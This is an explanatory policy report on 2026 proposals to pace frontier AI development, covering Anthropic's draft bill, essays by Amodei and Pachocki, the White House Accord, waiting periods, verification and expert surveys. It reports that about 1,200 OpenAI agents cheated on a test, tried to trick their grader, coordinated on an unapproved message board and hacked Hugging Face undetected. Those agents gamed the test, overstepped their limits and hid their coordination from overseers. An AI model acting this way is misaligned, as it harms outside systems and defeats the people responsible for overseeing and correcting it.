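| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary, and only for hacking ability | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Compulsory, for four dangers | Several options, with or without a court |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Assessment by licensed organisations | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Compulsory, with registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

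The draft is narrower than the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a judge could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so automated research would not be grounds for stopping one. Companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

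It would also override some state laws, including California's. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* saw this as contradicting Anthropic's June framework, which said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The framework did allow Congress to override specific state rules, but only with a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed. The draft does not seem to meet that condition.

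## The calls of autumn 2026 to slow development

Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge stop a dangerous model, but it would not limit how fast companies build the next one. Before the company confirmed the draft in October, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had both called for slower progress. Both wrote after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that summer and attacked another company.

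### The Hugging Face incident and the staff letter

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and some of the test problems had no solution. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. In July they broke into Hugging Face as part of that effort, and they also tried to trick the automated system that graded them. At least one agreed, for the group's sake, to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express) reports that the agents had by then been breaking into other systems for two months without anyone noticing.

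OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was published on 26 August and describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days on a message board nobody had approved. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is a personal impression, and agents trying to pass a test are very different from agents trying to seize power. But the incident showed that many copies of a model can together pursue an aim their developer never gave them.

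On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

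The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that people could sign without agreeing on how large the risks were or when to act. Many who signed the 2023 pause letter had no hope of getting the pause it demanded, so the narrower request probably reflects its signatories' views better. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) says Bloomberg had reported earlier that employees were circulating the letter. The letter does not mention Hugging Face, so the incident there may have drawn attention to it without being the reason for it.

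OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote as if that point was close.

### "An Alien Mind" and a resignation

Jakub Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind* on OpenAI's website on 6 September. He expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development over the next few years. He added that surpassing people in enough areas, even if not all, would make AI very useful or very dangerous.

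Pachocki regards alignment as the central problem of AI research and divides it in two. *Goal alignment* means that an AI tries to do the task it has been given, and *value alignment* means that it tries to do the right thing by human standards. The second matters more, and the difficulty is generalisation, which means getting values learned in training to guide the model in situations that training did not cover. The Hugging Face agents, for example, persistently pursued a good test score, but their values did not stop them from attacking a stranger's computers to get one.

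OpenAI has relied heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less effective. The main reason he still saw for scaling up was that the world may need strong AI to protect computer systems from attacks by other strong AI. He concluded that developers should speed up alignment research and slow capability growth. In his view, "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

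Pachocki gave no date or test result that would trigger a slowdown at OpenAI, although he wrote that the company would withhold further scaling "as needed". Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, saw a harder problem in Pachocki's reliance on AI systems to do alignment research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was giving such systems and recursive self-improvement priority over skills such as mathematics. An AI able to do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so using it to make AI development safer may also speed that development up.

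OpenAI published figures on that process the same day. Its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. The figure measures effort, not results, so it does not mean research had become four times as fast. The company said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, three days earlier, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

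On 8 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the AI industry. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes his estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He gave up his job to say so, which is good evidence that he is sincere and makes him harder to accuse of marketing than a chief executive. But outsiders can learn little from his resignation about whether his date is right.

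### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

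Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for better operations, longer testing and research into what happens inside models.

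He is probably right about the experiments, but a pause could have had uses besides alignment research. The 2023 letter asked developers to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and governments could have used it to pass laws and train the evaluators who were still lacking in 2026.

"Pacing" means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

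1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside assessors continuous access close to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would have desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
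2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on such limits, so they would need a waiver from the government. Amodei thinks regulation would work best because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with China, starting with narrow ones such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. Later agreements could cover testing before release and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A full pause is the last and least likely stage.

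Amodei acknowledges a tension in the third step. He wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls, better security and action against companies that copy American models. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. But he also fears a botnet within a year, so by his own estimates the agreement with China could come years after the danger it is meant to prevent.

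*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, compares Amodei's plan with a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei expects roughly this from China and would prevent it by restricting its access to chips. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and a chip shortage does not have that effect. If that is right, showing Beijing the evidence from incidents like the one in July could achieve more than Amodei's plan allows for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the premise that a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, given that manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

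### The first responses

Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with his essay. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI and promised to admit independent evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The promise to admit evaluators is a stronger commitment than expressing agreement because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

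Trump rejected the idea within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In China, the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei wants to deny China chips. A Chinese official who might favour a slowdown could find it hard to defend a plan openly meant to keep China behind.

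Some members of Congress had called for action before either essay appeared. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence three days before "An Alien Mind". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia and a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had named the Hugging Face incident as a possible catalyst for legislation. He wanted companies to be required to report such incidents, because without that requirement he could not be sure this one was unprecedented. The essays could not have prompted these responses, which are evidence of the incident's influence instead.

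### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

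The companies committed to four layers of control, described in the first, third, fourth and fifth rows of the table. The table compares the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, with the two September essays.

| The Accord | The essays | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Companies monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Pachocki wants better monitoring, and Amodei wants checks on training as well as on finished models | Close, though leading companies already did much of this |
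| They ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways | Amodei gives such hacking as a reason to slow down | Close, but the incident alone could explain it |
| An internal team checks that the controls work | Not one of Amodei's three steps | None |
| An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | Amodei's embedded evaluators | Partial, with no permanent presence or employee-like access |
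| An independent board committee oversees the work | Not one of Amodei's three steps | None |
| Companies meet to set standards and best practices | Amodei's second step | Partial, with no limit on the rate of progress |
| It "may make sense" to turn these measures into law later | Amodei wants regulation of all leading American companies | Weak |
| No clause | Both want slower development | Missing |
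| No clause | Both want international coordination | Missing |

The argument that the essays influenced the Accord relies on the external evaluator, the timing and Amodei's signature. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", but he did not claim there to have caused the similarity. Anthropic had proposed independent evaluators in June, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had proposed licensed assessors in July, so the Accord's drafters could have found the idea in several places. The Accord's internal team and board committee look more like ordinary corporate auditing than anything in the essays.

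The missing clauses are evidence against the essays having influenced the terms. Both authors mainly wanted slower development, which Trump had refused two weeks earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. There is no record of instrumental use, in which policymakers apply a source directly to a decision. But the essays may have made external evaluation easier to agree on, since Altman had already accepted it in response to Amodei.

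The Accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord specifies no common testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". Vance also preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Senator Warner said Trump was not serious about the risks. An executive order signed the same day told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, a change that did not come from either essay.

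The essays had a clearer effect on the companies than on the government. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

### Five principles and two delays

The second part of Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November. He still opposed a pause, but he now outlined a law with five elements.

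- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** What Anthropic had volunteered to do would become compulsory for all frontier companies.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
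- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed a set threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

This goes well beyond the June proposals, which dealt mainly with models that companies release, and beyond the company's October draft. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, whereas the October draft would override some state laws.

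The waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop in recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company finishes a model in March that could speed up its research. Without a rule, the company starts using the model to develop its successor the same day. With a 90-day wait, the company has to rely on older models until June, and evaluators have that time to look for problems in the new one. The same wait applies to every later model the rule covers.

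Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed a *pretraining* run (the long first stage of building a new model) by six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
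| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up while AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous abilities in general | No separate estimate |

These are medians of wide distributions, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller. The estimates come from the group's own forecasting model, and changes to its inputs have moved Kokotajlo's predicted dates by more than a year within a few months. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low, but the figure for the 60 to 90 day wait is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could weaken it by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait.

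The differences between the measures are more reliable than the exact figures. Postponing a training run for six weeks delays progress by only a few days, because researchers keep improving their methods with the help of existing models and the run then starts with better methods. A waiting period keeps a company's researchers from using each better model as soon as it is built, so even a short wait can add up.

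None of the measures provides the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, delaying the automation of office work by a year would require a waiting period of about seven months. His proposed agency could set one that long, but that would be much more demanding than the policy in the headline.

Lifland welcomed the waiting period and supported the first three principles, but he and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an international deal such as Plan A. On the fifth principle, they would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a threshold.

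### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic filed a draft for a stock listing in early June, the same month as its policy proposals, according to The Decoder. It went public on 19 November at $83 a share and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The first pacing essay therefore appeared during preparations for the sale, and the second came out 11 days after it.

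Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and he does not think the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that heavy rules would protect established companies from newcomers, who could not afford to comply. A waiver from competition law would add to that worry, since rivals allowed to agree on a slowdown could find it easier to agree on other things.

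Trump meant his question about leaders who seek ruinous regulation to suggest that nobody does. The New Indian Express notes that the economist George Stigler had answered it half a century earlier, arguing that industries usually get the regulation they want and benefit from it.

Self-interest explains some parts of the proposals better than others. A freeze on new models would suit the leading company, because nobody could overtake it. A waiting period would suit it much less, because it would have to leave its best model idle while competitors used older models to close the gap. More than 1,100 employees of competing companies had also asked for the ability to slow down, and many of them would gain nothing from a rise in Anthropic's share price. This answers the charge that pacing was a sales pitch for one company, but leaves the cartel charge unanswered, because the established companies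 share an interest in keeping others out.

Anthropic's sacrifices so far are weak evidence for or against its sincerity. By Lifland's estimates, its six-week delay would set its progress back by only days. Keeping up a 14-day wait while competitors used their newest models immediately would set it back more, and would be better evidence of sincerity than publishing another essay.

The evaluators may also have conflicts of interest. The American Conservative reports that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluation was biased, and METR's report on OpenAI was critical.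 But a company that chooses and pays its own evaluators will struggle to convince outsiders. As a remedy, Anthropic's June framework proposed letting the government rate evaluators and assign them at random.

### Checking a delay from outside

A delay is hard to verify because only the company knows its original schedule. When Anthropic announces that it postponed a training run by six weeks, outsiders cannot tell whether the run would otherwise have started on time or whether the engineers were still waiting for chips.

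Verification is harder between countries. The New Indian Express compares pacing AI development with two arms-control agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The SALT agreements, which Amodei offers as a model for a speed limit, capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

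Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the logs to see which model the researchers had used on a given day, so a waiting period should be easier to check than a postponed training run. The evaluator would still have to decide whether code or data produced by a new model had been used in the next one.

The July investigation shows how the terms of access can limit an inquiry. OpenAI let METR examine only one week of a two-month episode and allowed its researchers into the company's offices for only a few days. The researchers had so much material to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the model's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' explanations, and the investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

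The newer arrangements are better but still limited. Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For everyone else, verification means trusting the few people who have seen the evidence. That may be enough for an American law, since a regulator could question those people. It would not satisfy the Chinese government, and no Chinese company has offered to admit American evaluators in return.

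### Who could stop a model

Amodei would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. An agency with that power could stop research that nobody outside the company has seen, or lengthen a waiting period that other companies had already completed. The Commerce Department's unpublished June order, which cut off two of Anthropic's models, is a recent reason to worry about how officials might use that power.

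Amodei's safeguard is a "well-defined administrative process" that rules out arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because researchers do not yet know how to measure the risks reliably. He still supports the power because he thinks companies are even less likely to weigh the public's interest against their own. His argument is a reasonable answer to people who would leave the decision to the companies, but it does not limit what an administration could do to a company it dislikes.

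Fixed rules would leave officials less room for abuse, because a uniform waiting period or a cap on computing power requires fewer judgements than a finding that a model is unacceptably dangerous. But a fixed rule will sometimes delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Amodei's waiting period falls between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgement, since an official would still decide which models are significantly more capable and when to extend the wait.

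Pachocki also warned that power could become extremely concentrated if a few people with large computers could do work that once took thousands of experts, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Those people could work for a government as easily as for a company, so a law that let officials halt private research while their own agencies kept using the most capable models would not remove that danger.

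## The accounts compared, and what surveys and experiments add

The two tables below compare the nine accounts on the same questions. "None" means that an account gives no answer.

| Account | AI it has in mind | Expected date | What drives the change | Main danger | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | AI that does an AI researcher's whole job, then superintelligence | 2027, with superintelligence soon after | More effective compute, then automated research | China steals the models or takes the lead | None |
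| Amodei's and Altman's essays on benefits | Powerful AI (Amodei), superintelligence (Altman) | 2026 at the earliest (Amodei), roughly 2030 to 2035 (Altman) | Huge numbers of AI workers speed up research | Amodei sets dangers aside, Altman names lost jobs and scarce computing power | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | The most capable general-purpose models | None, but four scenarios for 2030 | More computing power and better algorithms | Eight risks, unranked | None of its own |
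| AI 2027 | Superintelligence | December 2027 in the story, later in the authors' own forecasts | AI automates AI research | AI that deceives its makers and takes over, or a few people who control it | None |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | A general-purpose tool like electricity | Gradual change over decades | Organisations slowly rearrange their work | People use AI to exploit others | None |
| California report | Frontier models | None | None | Harms that outsiders cannot foresee because developers hold the evidence | None |
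| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Superintelligence | None | Training produces goals nobody chose | Extinction | Close to certain if anyone builds it with current methods |
| Amodei's essays of January and June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | AI increasingly builds its successors | Five, including AI with its own aims, biological weapons and dictatorship | None |
| The autumn 2026 essays | AI that improves itself | The next few years | Recursive self-improvement | Large groups of misaligned agents | None |

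| Account | Main benefit | Remedy | China | Authors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | A military lead for democracies | A government project in secure labs | Stay ahead of it and stop it stealing models | An investment fund for AGI |
| Amodei's and Altman's essays on benefits | Up to a century of biology in a decade (Amodei), cheap intelligence (Altman) | An alliance of democracies (Amodei), more chips and power plants (Altman) | Keep a lead over it (Amodei), none (Altman) | Both run AI companies |
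| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Better diagnosis, teaching and research | None, by design | None | Governments commissioned it |
| AI 2027 | Prosperity, in one of two endings | None, but a US-China deal in the sequel | A rival that might accept a deal | A reputation for accuracy, and donations |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Productivity that grows over decades | Resilience | None, though it expects export controls to fail | Academic reputations |
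| California report | Mentioned in general terms | Disclosure and outside evaluation | None | The governor picked its leaders, one of whom had criticised SB 1047 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Whatever a safe superintelligence could do, much later | A ban, under a treaty | A partner with a veto | A long campaign, and donations |
| Amodei's essays of January and June 2026 | New medicines | Compulsory tests, and power to block models | Deny it chips | Runs Anthropic |
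| The autumn 2026 essays | Strong AI to defend computer systems (Pachocki) | Slower development, with evaluators inside companies | Widen the lead, then negotiate (Amodei) | Senior posts at OpenAI and Anthropic |

Only Yudkowsky and Soares commit themselves on the odds of catastrophe. An official who wants a probability has to look elsewhere, mostly to surveys.

### Three disagreements behind the rest

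Most of the differences in the tables come from disagreement over three questions. One is how quickly a capable model changes life outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, because hospitals and factories have to reorganise before they gain much. In AI 2027, the decisive events happen on one company's computers, so slow adoption elsewhere hardly affects the outcome. An official who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can watch the effects and adjust, but one who agrees with AI 2027 has to act before many effects are visible.

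The accounts also differ on how hard alignment is. Altman writes one sentence about it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk, the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it could take decades. Their remedies get stricter in the same order. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid the question by proposing limits on what an AI can access, which should work whatever the AI's goals are.

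The accounts also disagree about whether rivals can reach an agreement and keep it. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will race no matter what the United States does. MIRI and the AI Futures Project think inspectors could verify a deal. California's experts could leave China out, because a state can make its companies publish safety plans without an international agreement.

A different estimate of how long it will take to fix alignment can change the whole policy. Amodei in his autumn essays and Yudkowsky and Soares all think that today's training methods can produce AI with harmful aims, and that a safe superintelligence would do enormous good. If an extra year or two is enough to fix alignment, then waiting periods make sense and a long ban would let people die of curable diseases. But a 90-day wait achieves almost nothing if the work takes thirty years. Amodei has said Anthropic would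 stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, so a longer estimate should move him towards a halt, although he would still doubt that anyone could enforce one.

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project team that wrote AI 2040 worked at OpenAI or alongside people who did. They expect automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence, and they worry about Chinese spies. They disagree about whether Beijing would accept a deal that both sides could check, so Aschenbrenner wants a national project while the AI Futures Project wants a joint delay. Even Lifland would resume development if China seemed determined to race.

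### What AI researchers think

The most widely cited survey figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered to pay them to take part. 2,778 people, or 15 percent, did so. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the 50 percent date had been 2060.

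These dates depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked another group when machines could take over every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, and the 50 percent date was 2116. The format also mattered. People who had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent gave answers that implied about 2040, while those who had to give the chance for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, gave answers that implied about 2057. Because the two formats produced dates 17 years apart, 2047 is not a precise consensus.

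The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that such AI would turn out as badly as human extinction, and the mean was 9 percent because a minority gave much higher odds. On three more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answers were 5 or 10 percent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to these outcomes. Yet only 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39 percent chose faster progress.

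Those two results are hard to reconcile. Under the earlier calculation about a ban, a 5 percent risk would justify a delay of up to about 14 years if the delay removed the whole risk. Researchers may doubt that a delay would make AI safer, or they may not have thought through what their 5 percent estimate implies. Only about 8 percent had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

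In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities at all. They think the format hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and they note that the group behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. In mid-2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and asked what one thing worried them most. About 7.6 percent began the survey, and the final sample of 4,260 was about 4 percent of those invited.

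Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. That goes a little too far, because a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. The 3 percent also excludes worries about alignment and control, which were counted separately at another 4 percent. But the result is a good reason not to quote the 5 percent figure as if extinction were researchers' main concern. In the same sample, 87 percent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

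They cite a smaller survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that bears directly on Aschenbrenner's method. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got much more alarming answers in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The mean estimate for dangerous capabilities, which include deception and weapons development, was 21.5 percent.

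Much of the alarm comes from how broadly the survey defined a catastrophe. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, caused over $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The botnet that Amodei fears would meet this definition even if it killed nobody. When Saeri and colleagues asked about a world with pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including concentration of power, and unemployment and inequality.

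### A standing panel of forecasters

The surveys of researchers predate the AI agents of 2026. The best source for newer timeline forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Experts took the panel's early surveys seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

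The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Counting the remaining 20 percent as "not this century" moves the experts' median date to about 2057.

The panel's AGI must beat 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Aschenbrenner's AGI only has to do AI research. His date for AGI and the panel's are more than 20 years apart. The different definitions explain some of that gap, but most of it is real disagreement, because he expected superintelligence soon after AGI.

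The institute also asked experts how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. They gave a 35 percent chance that it would rank with electricity and another 35 percent chance that it would rank higher, with agriculture or even the rise of humans. Among those who had also answered in 2025, the share who chose the electricity level as the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Narayanan has also compared AI to electricity, so he is close to the typical expert on this question.

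The panel's next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths, a far higher threshold than Saeri and colleagues set. The institute specified how fast AI would progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's odds of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
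|---|---|---|---|
| AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts who disagree about how fast AI will progress should therefore disagree about its dangers too, even if they agree on everything else. Assuming rapid progress also raised the experts' estimate of the chance that at least two of today's largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, to about 25 percent. Amodei worries about this risk, but many surveys of AI risk leave it out.

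Experts expect much slower economic growth from AI than company leaders do. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* (2026) summarises the survey by Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI industry insiders expected the American economy to grow by more than 4 percent a year. The forecast attributed to Amodei was 10 to 15 percent.

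The institute asked panel members what share of the panel would later say that AI matched a given scenario, but it first reported the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. It changed the report after critics objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The corrected text says that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose rapid progress in 2030, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23 percent chance.

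Estimates of small probabilities are even less reliable. When the institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) reports that a question asking for odds of "1 in X" produced an answer 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues, who discuss the same kind of result, explain that the respondents were college graduates without special expertise and that the lower answers followed examples of very unlikely events. Experts' answers may vary less, but the difference between 2 and 5 percent is still not a sound basis for policy.

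Most of the nine accounts are unusual compared with all these groups. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect very capable AI about two decades before the median expert does. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of an outcome that the median researcher gives a 5 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the middle on dates and on what to worry about, but 58 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many surveyed experts expect slow progress and still fear disaster, a combination that is rare among the nine accounts.

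### Single opinions from 2026

Some well-known researchers expect AGI much sooner than the panel does, or see much more danger. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. The panel's median for a less extreme catastrophe by 2050 was 5 percent, even with rapid progress. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but he did not give a number.

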